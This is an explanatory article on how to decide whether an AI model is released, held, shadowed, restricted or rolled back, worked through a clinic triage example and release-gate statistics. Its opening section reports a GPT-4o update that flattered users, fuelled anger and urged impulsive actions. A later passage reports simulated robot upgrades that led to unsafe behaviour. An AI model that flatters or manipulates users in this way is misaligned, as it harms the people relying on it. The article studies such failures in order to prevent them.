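# Release gates for AI systems: choosing shadow mode, rollback or rejection from the evidence available

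## What a release gate decides

A release gate is a point at which stated evidence determines whether a new or changed AI model may move closer to real use. The model being considered is called the candidate. It would replace the incumbent, which is whatever does the job now, whether an older model or a group of people.

Most of the work at a release gate is choosing among several options between releasing a candidate to everyone and rejecting it. These options exist because AI models are less predictable than ordinary software, and test scores from before release leave out much of what happens afterwards. Releasing whatever scores well in testing works fairly well for ordinary software, because a program that gave the right output for an input yesterday will usually give it again today.

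### Why a good test score is not enough

Much of the evidence at a gate comes from offline tests, in which the team runs the candidate on a stored set of inputs and scores the outputs. These tests are cheap and harm nobody, but they cover only what somebody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions, behaviour that no test in the release process had tracked. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

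Even a test that measures the right thing can use inputs that differ from live ones in easily overlooked ways. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste set questions into their own accounts. They then put the same questions to the same models through an API, which carries no memory of any user. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% in people's accounts. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, the accounts produced all four answers. The study used only 13 questions, and the researchers picked the multiple-choice ones because the answers already varied, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its usual size.

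The form of the test also affects which faults a release gate catches. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a bank of fixed questions with simulated users who each had a goal to reach over a whole conversation. Good answers to the fixed questions did not predict success in the conversations. In 23% of the scenarios where the user first wanted a fact and then an action, the agent gave the correct fact but failed to carry out the action. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested upgrades to simulated robots. Of the faults that its pre-release checks caught, 40% were missed by isolated tests and appeared only when the new version ran on live inputs beside the old one.

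An agent's score also varies randomly from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 task attempts in all. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero did not remove the variation. A candidate that beats the incumbent by two or three points in one run may therefore be no better.

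An overall score can stay steady across runs while the results of individual tests change. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, the overall scores from five runs with the same setup had a standard deviation of less than one point on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

Averages also hide lasting differences between kinds of case. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors. Two had almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but on their weakest topics the first scored 86.96% and the second 89.66%. A third averaged 88.65%, but scored 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science.

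*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes MIT research on models that read chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there stayed high. The researchers were searching for patients on whom the ranking did not hold, so 75% is not typical. But they also found models that had improved overall while becoming worse for patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. A team looking only at the average would have released those models as upgrades.

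Offline tests are still useful for rejecting a candidate, but passing them is weak evidence on its own that the candidate should be released.

### The clinic example

Suppose a clinic receives 5,000 patient messages a day and uses software to sort them so that staff read the urgent ones first. About 2% of the messages are urgent, or 100 a day. A fifth of all messages are noisy, meaning they contain ordinary flaws such as typing errors, bad scans or missing fields. If noisy messages are urgent as often as clean ones, 80 of the urgent messages are clean and 20 are noisy.

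The failure that matters most is a missed urgent message, one that the software files as routine. Before the test, the clinic set a limit that a candidate may miss at most 8% of urgent messages, both overall and in each group, clean and noisy.

The limits are separate because an overall average can hide a high miss rate in a small group. A candidate that missed 5% of the 80 clean urgent messages each day would miss four. It could also miss four of the 20 noisy ones, a rate of 20%, and its overall miss rate would still be exactly 8%. Patients who type badly or send blurred scans would be four times as likely to have an urgent message missed, and the overall rate would not show it.

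The incumbent misses 6% of clean urgent messages and 7% of noisy ones. That comes to 4.8 and 1.4 misses a day, or 6.2 in total among 100 urgent messages. The limit and the incumbent's record help catch different problems. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for engineers, recommends checking a new version against the previous one to catch a sudden drop in quality, and against a fixed threshold to catch a slow decline over many versions. At the clinic, a candidate that missed 7.8% in both groups would be within the limit but worse than the incumbent.

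### The options, by exposure and reversibility

The options differ in two ways. The first is exposure, the number of real cases the candidate can affect. At the clinic, full release exposes all 100 urgent messages a day, while release to 5% of messages exposes about five.

The second is reversibility, or how fast the team can undo the candidate's effects. This is harder to judge than it looks because switching the software back and repairing what it has already done are separate jobs. The clinic might restore the old sorter in minutes, but a patient whose urgent message sat in the routine queue overnight has already waited. Lonkar (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*: rollback "restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions".

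| Option | When | What happens | Real cases the candidate can affect | How fast the team can undo its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Before release | The team decides not to release this version | None | Nothing to undo |
| Hold | Before release | No release yet, because the evidence supports neither release nor rejection | None | Nothing to undo |
| Shadow mode | Before release | The candidate receives live inputs and the team records its outputs, but nobody sees or acts on them | None, if the outputs really stay sealed off | Nothing to undo |
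| Limited release | First step of release | The candidate acts on a small share of real cases or users | Only that share | Quickly for new cases; there are few past ones to repair |
| Release with fallback controls | At release | The candidate acts, but hands some cases to a person, an older model or a fixed rule | Every case that the controls let through | Before any harm where a control catches the case; otherwise as for full release |
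| Full release | At release | The candidate acts on all cases | All | Slowest, because there are the most past cases to find and repair |
| Restriction | After release | The team cuts the share or the kinds of cases that the candidate handles | Fewer than before | At once for the cases removed; past effects remain |
| Rollback | After release | The team returns live traffic to the previous version | None once the switch is complete | From minutes to a day or so for new cases; past effects remain |

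In replay, the candidate runs on recorded past inputs. Replay can substitute for shadow mode or come before it, and like shadow mode, it affects no real cases.

Some of these terms vary between companies. Engineers usually call a limited release a canary release. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, uses "fallback" to mean replacing a whole model with a simple rule after something goes wrong. A fallback control in the table instead handles one case at a time while the candidate stays in service. Teams can also combine options, and a limited release pairs naturally with fallback controls.

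### Decisions before release and after it

Before release, the team decides how much exposure to give the candidate. The team can reject it, hold it, run it in shadow mode, release it to a few cases, or release it with fallback controls. After release, the team can only reduce that exposure, by restricting the candidate or rolling it back.

Large companies automate part of this second stage. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes releasing software changes in steps, with a wait after each one while automatic checks monitor the affected machines. If a check fails, the system rolls back or pauses the change and notifies the engineers responsible. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a similar system that customers can use for AI models. It shifts traffic to the new model gradually and can return it to the old one automatically.

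Automation helps only with harm that the checks can detect. In the ChatGPT case, the update reached all users on a Friday, and OpenAI wasn't sure that something was wrong until Sunday. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to soften the behaviour, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Recognising the problem therefore took longer than reversing it. Rollback can also fail. In a simulation by Qin and colleagues, rolling back restored a safe working state only about 80% of the time when conditions drifted after an upgrade. A team that relies on rollback should probably test it before the release that might need it.

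Some papers use "rollback" for refusing a build that was never live. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) defines three possible decisions, which are promote, hold and rollback. A build given a rollback decision is "immediately rejected" while still in staging, the rehearsal environment before release. Maiorano's paper on simulated users has the same three labels. The first paper reports two rollback-grade builds. The gate stopped both before release, so in the table's terms they were rejections, not live failures.

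### The asymmetry of evidence

One rule governs the choice among all these options. Wider exposure needs evidence of safety, while reducing exposure needs only credible evidence of harm.

A team can make two mistakes at a release gate, and one is usually more harmful than the other. If the team holds back a good candidate, it loses time but can release the candidate next week. If it releases a bad one, some of the damage may be irreparable by the time anyone notices.

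Missing evidence therefore never counts in the candidate's favour. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, calls this rule "no implicit pass". When evidence is missing, the result can be "not evaluable" or a review by a person, but never promotion. If the clinic's test set contained no noisy urgent messages, the candidate would have no recorded misses in that group, but the right decision would still be to hold.

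The rule also applies to OpenAI's decision on the ChatGPT update. Under the rule, a few testers' impressions only had to be credible enough to justify keeping exposure small while somebody looked into them. OpenAI instead asked whether those impressions were enough to withhold the update despite good test results, and the results were bound to outweigh them. OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking launches on such signals even when test results are good.

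The EU's AI Act contains a version of the same rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its high-risk AI system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even without proof of a breach. This applies to systems already on the market or in service. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

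Caution does have drawbacks. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, robots that took every upgrade immediately completed 72.9% of their tasks, against 67.4% for robots whose upgrades had to pass the checks. By the last round, though, 60% of the unchecked upgrades led to unsafe behaviour, and none of the checked ones did. Holding a candidate also keeps the incumbent's faults in place. If a candidate would miss four urgent messages a day at the clinic instead of 6.2, a 30-day hold means about 66 avoidable misses. That is a reason to gather evidence quickly rather than to release without it. The rule is weakest when the incumbent is doing serious harm, because going back to it may then be the more dangerous choice.

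"Credible" is also a requirement. The clinic could learn very little from one missed urgent message after release, since the incumbent misses about six a day. Twelve confirmed misses in one day would be enough reason to restrict the candidate while someone investigates whether it has broken the limit. They would not prove that it had, since chance alone could produce that many even if its true miss rate were exactly 8%.

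## Writing the criteria before the test

Requiring evidence of safety before wider exposure only helps if the team has already agreed what counts as evidence. So the team writes down its criteria before it runs the test. One page is often enough. The criteria cover what the candidate will be compared with, which failures matter, how many of them the team will tolerate, and what it will do after each possible result.

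### What goes into the criteria

The team should first measure the incumbent on the same cases it will use for the candidate, because the candidate's results mean little without a comparison. This applies even if the incumbent is a group of people. Staff also miss urgent messages, and assuming they don't would make the candidate look unfairly poor.

Next, the team names the groups it will measure separately, which at the clinic are clean and noisy messages. A team that divides its results into groups after the test can nearly always find one where the candidate does well, and can easily overlook one where it does badly.

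Critical failures, which are too serious to average with the rest, go on a separate list, and one confirmed case stops the release. The clinic lists two: a message that disappears from every queue unread, and a message shown to the wrong patient. "Confirmed" means that somebody has checked that the fault is in the candidate and not in the test. The list should be short. A missed urgent message is serious, but the incumbent misses about six a day, so stopping the release after one miss would block even a much better candidate.

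For other failures, the team sets a limit, such as the clinic's 8%, and a margin, which is how much worse than the incumbent a candidate may be and still pass. The clinic sets the margin at one percentage point in each group. The incumbent misses 6% of clean urgent messages and 7% of noisy ones, so a candidate may miss up to 7% of the clean ones and 8% of the noisy ones. For clean messages the margin is stricter than the limit, and for noisy ones both give the same maximum. The margin allows some deterioration because no test can show that two models are exactly equal, and because the candidate may be better in some other way, such as speed.

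If the margin were the only criterion, three releases that are each one point worse than the last could take the clinic from 6% to 9% without any of them failing. Researchers who study medical approvals call this "bio-creep". In simulations of repeated updates to medical software, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found that it occurred regularly under policies with no guarantee on their error rates. Two policies with such guarantees controlled it and could still approve useful updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only if the data's distribution stays the same, and a clinic's messages change with the seasons. The clinic's fixed limit is simpler and stops the decline at 8%.

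The team then writes down what each result will trigger:

| Result of the clinic's offline test | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| Both groups clearly within the limit and the margin, no critical failure | Moves the candidate to shadow mode |
| One group clearly outside | Does not let the candidate decide messages in that group; may consider fallback controls |
| Both groups clearly outside | Rejects this version |
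| Too few cases to tell, or results missing | Holds, and collects the missing evidence |
| One confirmed critical failure | Stops the release of this version, whatever the other results |

The team should also use statistics to decide in advance how many cases the test needs to give a clear result.

Missing evidence needs its own row because a good score can distract from it. The gate in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a paper on how AI agents recover from failures, checks the records before the scores. If the records are incomplete, it holds the candidate, even when the scores match those of a candidate it would promote. A request to repeat the test cannot override the hold.

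The criteria also state who will make the decision and how the system will be graded. The grading method deserves more care than it usually gets, because many teams now use one AI model to grade another. *AGO AI Quality Gate* tested two such graders on 1,200 answers for their ability to spot departures from the source documents. The cheaper grader did barely better than chance, although its output was always in the right format and its explanations were plausible. The stronger one did much better overall but was still weak on legal contracts. AGO therefore requires comparing the grader with human labels for each kind of work, and again whenever the grading model changes.

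### Why the criteria come before the results

Suppose the clinic tests a candidate that misses 4% of clean urgent messages and 11% of noisy ones. It would miss 3.2 clean and 2.2 noisy messages a day, or 5.4 in total, compared with the incumbent's 6.2. Without a written limit for noisy messages, somebody would correctly point out that the total had improved, and somebody else might say that the noisy test messages were unusually bad. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody would have looked for them if the candidate had done well on noisy messages.

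A limit set in advance means that the clinic considered the trade between the two groups of patients before it knew which candidate would benefit, though it doesn't prove that the clinic made the right trade. OpenAI had no rule set in advance for its testers' unease about the ChatGPT update.

When the clinic sets a limit before the test, a bad choice will sometimes block a good candidate. The clinic can then change the limit, but it should record the reason and apply the new limit to a test it has not yet run. AGO keeps its thresholds in numbered versions and saves a copy with every decision, so anyone can check later which rules applied.

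### How strict the limits should be

How strict a limit should be depends mostly on the harm that a wrong release would do before the team reversed it. A rough estimate is:

**expected harm = exposed cases per day × extra failure rate × cost per failure × days until reversal**

The extra failure rate is how much more often the candidate fails than the incumbent. The days until reversal include the time it takes to notice the problem.

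Engineers who run large online services make similar estimates. Google Cloud's *Know thy enemy* ranks risks by expected loss, based on how often a failure happens and how long recovery takes. It then compares that loss with the downtime the team has agreed to accept each year. Other guidance from Google Cloud counts the time to detect a failure separately from the time to repair it. Slides from a 2018 USENIX conference recommend multiplying probability by cost instead of using a risk matrix, which they call easy to understand but "terrible for prioritization".

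The clinic's software can miss an urgent message, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a routine message as urgent. Somebody has to read the routine message anyway, so a false alarm adds only the ten seconds or so it takes to move the message to the other queue. The clinic's managers decide that preventing one missed urgent message is worth ten hours of staff time. That figure is a judgement, but writing it down lets others challenge it. The table compares a candidate that is one percentage point worse than the incumbent on each kind of mistake.

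| | Missed urgent message | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed cases per day | 100 urgent | 4,900 routine |
| Extra failures per day at one point worse | 1 | 49 |
| Cost per failure, in staff time | 10 hours | 10 seconds |
| Days until reversal | 7, because misses come to light through complaints and a weekly check | 1, because staff see them at once |
| Expected harm | 70 hours | About 8 minutes |

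The extra missed messages do about 500 times as much harm as the extra false alarms, so the clinic can set a much looser limit on false alarms. If the incumbent wrongly marks 6% of routine messages as urgent, the clinic might set a limit of 10% and a margin of three points. A candidate at 9% would then pass, and staff would have 147 more messages a day to move, which would take about 25 minutes.

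The formula can understate the harm from less serious errors. A candidate that passes stays in service, so those 25 minutes recur every day until a new version replaces it. If both kinds of mistake lasted equally long, the missed messages would count for about 73 times as much, not 500. The formula also gives the four-hundredth false alarm of the day the same weight as the first. At a rate of 10%, the urgent queue would hold 490 false alarms and fewer than 100 urgent messages, and staff might start to skim. The clinic therefore still needs a limit on false alarms.

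Limits can also be too strict. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that time spent reducing risk takes engineers away from features that users would notice, and recommends choosing a suitable tolerance for each service. If a team sets the strictest limit for every error, mistakes that hardly matter may lead it to reject candidates that would have helped people.

### A gate with five measures

The gate that Maiorano published in March 2026 has criteria explicit enough to check. It tested an assistant for marketing analysis that was still in development. Each new build answered a bank of test questions, and the gate compared the results with five thresholds. It promoted a build that met all five, rejected one that fell below 70% of any threshold, and held anything in between for engineers to examine.

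| Measure | Needed to pass | Refused outright | Range in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with a useful answer | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept through a longer research conversation | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% in every run |
| Response time, met by 95% of answers | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
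| Answers that cite sources where they should | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |

Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs and refused two, both at the very start. Those two builds completed all their tasks but cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. Without the measure for sources, the gate would have promoted both, which is a good argument for judging several measures separately. The study is weaker evidence for the exact thresholds, because both builds were far below the 80% line and no run landed in the range that leads to a hold.

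The 70% rule has a serious flaw. The threshold for safety tests is 95%, and 70% of that is 66.5%, so a build that fails 30% of its safety tests is only held. A hold stops automatic promotion, but it puts that build in the same category as one that passes 94%, and the reviewer has to account for the difference.

The rule also becomes more lenient as the threshold becomes stricter. For completed tasks, the failure rate can rise from the permitted 20% to 44%, a little over double, before the gate refuses a build. For safety, it can rise from 5% to 33.5%, nearly sevenfold. Maiorano suggests a safety threshold of at least 99% for healthcare. At 99%, a build could fail at about 30 times the permitted rate before the gate refused it. At the clinic, where a candidate must catch 92% of urgent messages, the refusal line would be 64.4%, or almost 36 missed messages a day. Basing the refusal line on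 the failure rate would be better. Refusing any build that fails twice as often as permitted would put the safety line at 90%.

Most of the thresholds also came from the system being judged. Before the study, the assistant normally completed about 92–95% of its tasks and cited sources 88–95% of the time, so Maiorano set both thresholds at 80% to leave room for variation. A system's own record is a sensible basis for a margin because it shows when something has changed, but it can't show how many failures users can tolerate. Maiorano based only the response-time threshold on users' behaviour, after people testing the assistant regularly gave up after 15 seconds.

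Criteria also need to specify whether higher or lower values are better. The study's published pseudocode treats response time like the other measures, as if higher were better. As written, it would block any build that answered in under 10.5 seconds. The actual gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted a run that answered in 8.0 seconds.

Maiorano also checked the gate's verdicts against human judgement. Two people and an AI grader assessed 60 test cases, of which the gate had failed 20 and passed 40, without seeing those verdicts. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.13 between the gate and the AI grader, 0.17 and 0.00 between the gate and each of the two people, and 0.36 between the two people.

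According to Maiorano, the low figures show that the gate and the graders detect different faults. That is partly right, because 16 of the 20 failures were for slow responses, which nobody can see by reading an answer. But it doesn't explain the 40 cases that the gate passed. The AI grader rejected nine of them for faults in the content, including invented product features and answers that broke off early. A team could use this gate to catch slow or unsourced answers, but it would need another check for the quality of the answers.

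### Two later gates

In August 2026 Maiorano described a larger gate for the same assistant, with three layers of tests: fixed questions, follow-up questions, and simulated users with goals. By design, a release must pass all three layers to be promoted. In practice, the automatic gate uses only the results from the fixed questions, and people consult the other results when they decide.

That choice made a large difference. The fixed questions led to 29 holds and no refusals in 83 runs. The simulated users, in 21 runs on the official set of scenarios, led to seven refusals, 13 holds and one promotion. The promotion came in the last of nine runs dated the same day. Pass rates in those nine runs ranged from 57% to 70%, and the pass mark was 70%. The fixes between runs may have helped, but random variation could account for much of that range. Criteria should therefore say how many attempts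 a candidate gets and which of them count.

The newer gate also rejects a build only when its overall pass rate falls below 60%, so a build that failed every safety test could still be held rather than rejected if it passed enough of the others. The limit on response time had risen from 15 to 25 seconds "as the question bank grew". A larger question bank doesn't justify making users wait longer, and this was the only threshold that had been based on their behaviour. Maiorano set another limit, on how often simulated users may give up, at 30% after a first run in which 37% did, so it was at least stricter than the result that prompted it.

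AGO, published in October 2026, handles serious failures and missing evidence better. It has a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data or a missing required source, and any one of them blocks the whole run, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". If the AI grader returns a malformed score, the software sends the case to a person instead of converting the score into a valid one. But the list is long and includes formatting errors. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of answers, a run of 200 would have an 87% chance of at least one false block, so someone needs to confirm each flagged failure.

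AGO's comparison with the incumbent, which uses a margin of three percentage points, is less cautious. Its stricter setting promotes a candidate unless there is at least a 40% chance that the candidate is worse by more than the margin. In simulations with 20 to 200 test cases, this setting promoted 22–35% of candidates that were really five points worse, while a simple comparison of pass rates with the same margin promoted 29–42%. The stricter setting also blocked 24–49% of unchanged candidates or sent them to review. AGO's default setting promoted 30–44% of the worse candidates, so it was no real improvement on the simple comparison.

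### Criteria that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can have their criteria approved before they build the next version. They submit a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. According to the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

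Under the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, the plan must contain acceptance criteria for each change. If a change fails them, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. To guard against bio-creep, the maker must compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Developers must not have access to the test data, and a maker that intends to reuse the data must explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about them.

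One of the guidance's invented examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker's plan requires the new version to reduce false alarms significantly, while the share of real emergencies it detects must be statistically within a set margin of the original device's. The maker must therefore show that the new version is good enough, whereas under AGO's rule a candidate passes unless there is enough evidence that it is worse. The FDA's approach fits the principle that wider exposure needs evidence of safety, although it requires more test data.

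The guidance also restricts changes to the criteria themselves. In another invented example, a maker retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the approved plan. The maker must therefore submit a new application, even though the plan listed the software change. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too.

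Although the guidance is not binding and most AI systems are not medical devices, other teams can copy the main parts of the arrangement with little effort by having someone outside the project approve the criteria and any later changes to them. They can also plan for a release that goes wrong. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), written with the Canadian and British regulators, says that a plan can include ways to detect a change that misses its performance criteria and to stop or reverse it.

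## How much data separates pass, fail and undecided

The clinic's criteria let a candidate move on only if its results are clearly within the limit. How clear a result is depends on the number of cases. Four misses in 100 urgent messages and 40 in 1,000 are both 4%, but a candidate that really misses 8% of urgent messages would miss four or fewer in 100 about 9% of the time and almost never miss 40 or fewer in 1,000.

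### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range around the observed rate that allows for this luck. It estimates the true rate, which the clinic would see if it could test endless messages of the same kind. If the clinic repeated its test many times with fresh messages and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. This is different from saying that any one interval is 95% likely to contain it, though people often confuse the two.

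The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed failure rate. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in that rate, calculated as √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of cases). Miller (2024) recommended this method to AI developers in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when most published test scores had no error bars.

It works well with thousands of cases and badly with few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, for which they knew the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no mistakes, the usual interval shrinks to nothing, as if the test had proved the model perfect. For simple pass-or-fail results they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates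 from 1927 and is available in standard software. For x failures in n cases, the 95% Wilson interval is:

**centre = (x + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)**

**half-width = 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84)**

The choice of confidence interval formula can change the decision. For 4 misses in 100, the usual formula gives 0.2% to 7.8%, which is just inside the clinic's 8% limit. The Wilson interval is 1.6% to 9.8%, so its upper end is above the limit.

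### The three-way rule

A candidate passes if the whole interval lies below the limit and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the limit, the result is undecided. These are three possible results for clean urgent messages:

| Missed | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Result against the 8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 3.0% to 5.4% | Pass |
| 4 of 100 | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% | Undecided |
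| 130 of 1,000 | 13% | 11.1% to 15.2% | Fail |

Under this rule, a candidate whose true miss rate is exactly 8% passes about 2.5% of the time, because 5% of the intervals exclude the true rate and about half of those are too low.

An undecided result must never become a pass by default. A team breaks this rule whenever it releases a candidate because the test "found no significant harm". *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a candidate's true score is 20 points worse than the incumbent's, the team will tolerate a loss of five, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. A gate that releases unless it detects harm would release this candidate 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a gate that releases only on evidence of safety. The first gate also rewards teams for running smaller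 tests, which are less likely to detect harm.

After an undecided result, the clinic can collect more data, run the candidate in shadow mode, or consider fallback controls for the cases in doubt. More data helps most when the observed rate is well below the limit. If the candidate's true miss rate were 7.5%, the clinic would need about 23,000 clean urgent messages for an 80% chance of a pass. At 80 a day, that would take more than nine months, so fallback controls or a better candidate would be more sensible. If the clinic does collect more data, it should decide how much beforehand, because checking after every batch makes a lucky pass more likely.

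### Planning the size of the test

The same formula gives, in advance, the number of misses each test size allows. The last two columns give the chance of a pass for a candidate with a true miss rate of 4% and for one with a true miss rate of 6%, the same as the incumbent's.

| Clean urgent messages tested | Passes with at most | Fails with at least | Chance of a pass if the true rate is 4% | Chance of a pass if it is 6% |
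|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 misses | 14 misses | 23% | 6% |
| 200 | 8 | 24 | 59% | 15% |
| 500 | 28 | 52 | 97% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 63 | 97 | Over 99% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 136 | 184 | Over 99% | 94% |

A test of 100 messages is nearly useless here because even a good candidate would usually come out undecided. Five hundred messages are enough if the clinic expects the candidate to be much better than the limit. If the clinic expects the candidate only to match the incumbent, it needs about 2,000 messages, or 25 days' worth.

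The clinic has to find these urgent messages among everything it receives, including messages the incumbent filed as routine. If it used only those the incumbent marked urgent, it would leave out every urgent message the incumbent missed, and the incumbent would appear to have missed none.

### Failures that should never happen

For critical failures, such as a message that disappears from every queue, the clinic hopes to see none at all. But a test with no failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

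**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

**n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials, a team needs about 3,000 trials without one. The rule allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end. To match the 2.5% in the three-way rule, a team replaces the 3 with 3.7. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and said it was valid for more than 30 cases.

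The clinic receives 3,000 messages in less than a day, and every message, urgent or not, counts as a trial. But a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still allow five messages to disappear every day. To show that fewer than one disappears per month, the clinic would need 450,000 messages without a failure, which is 90 days of traffic, so testing alone is a poor way to establish that. An automatic count that compares messages received with messages queued would catch the fault directly.

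*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that the rule also applies to each group separately, using that group's number of cases. If 600 of the 3,000 messages are noisy, the test shows only that the failure rate for noisy messages is below about 1 in 200.

### Showing that a candidate is not much worse

The clinic must also check the candidate against its one-point margin. This is called a non-inferiority test, and the standard method comes from drug trials. Under the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), researchers fix the margin in advance and calculate a 95% interval for how much worse the new drug is than the old one. The new drug passes only if the upper end of that interval is below the margin. The European Union's medicines regulator, the EMA, recommends the same test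 and asks researchers to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds.

A margin can be based on the benefit measured in past trials, as in one of the FDA's examples. Trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, showed that it cut the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA decided that a newer drug, reteplase, should keep at least half of that benefit. The trial comparing the two drugs therefore had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

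*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses the same test to compare AI models. It counts a method as more efficient if the method's results are non-inferior and it uses less of some resource, such as computing time or human review.

A finding of "not significantly worse" is much weaker than a finding of non-inferiority. In *Our Own Jev* (2026), a comparison of AI models, one set of 111 test items could reliably detect differences of only about ten points, even between two runs of the same training recipe. According to the paper, a non-significant difference on so few items isn't evidence that two models are equal.

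A candidate can also pass while being measurably worse than the incumbent. The clinic would still pass a candidate if the interval for its extra misses ran from 0.2 to 0.9 points.

Careless testing is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because, the FDA warns, hiding a real difference can produce a false pass. Poor measurement also tends to hide differences in a trial meant to show that a drug is better, but there it makes the trial fail. If most of the clinic's test messages were so obvious that any software could sort them, every candidate would look as good as the incumbent. The clinic can check for this by including a model it knows to be worse, such as an old keyword filter, and seeing whether the test detects the difference.

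### Running both models on the same cases

The clinic should give the candidate and the incumbent the same messages. Some messages are hard for both models, and if each model had its own set, one might get more of the hard ones by chance. With shared messages, only those that the two models sort differently affect the comparison. If the candidate alone misses c messages and the incumbent alone misses b, then:

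**difference = (c − b) ÷ n**

**half-width = 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) ÷ n**

Suppose a cheaper candidate and the incumbent each miss 60 of 1,000 clean urgent messages. If they were tested on separate sets of 1,000, the interval for the difference would be about 2.1 points either side of zero. That interval contains the one-point margin, so the result would be undecided. If they were tested on the same 1,000 messages and both missed 48 of the same ones, each would have missed 12 that the other caught. The interval would then be 0.96 points either side of zero, a narrow pass. With separate sets, the clinic would need about 4,300 messages for each model to get an interval inside the margin.

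Pairing helps more when the two models agree more often. Miller calls it a "free" reduction in variance, because models usually do badly on the same questions. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them. The clinic's two models agree far more than that, so pairing reduces the variance by more than half.

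Miller also gives a formula for planning a paired test:

**cases needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference per case ÷ (difference to detect)²**

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For example, with a variance of 1/9, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 970 independent questions. At the clinic, the variance is 0.024 because the models disagree on 24 of 1,000 messages. The margin of 0.01 replaces the difference to detect, so the clinic needs about 1,900 messages. With only 1,000, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass about half the time, so the narrow pass above involved some luck.

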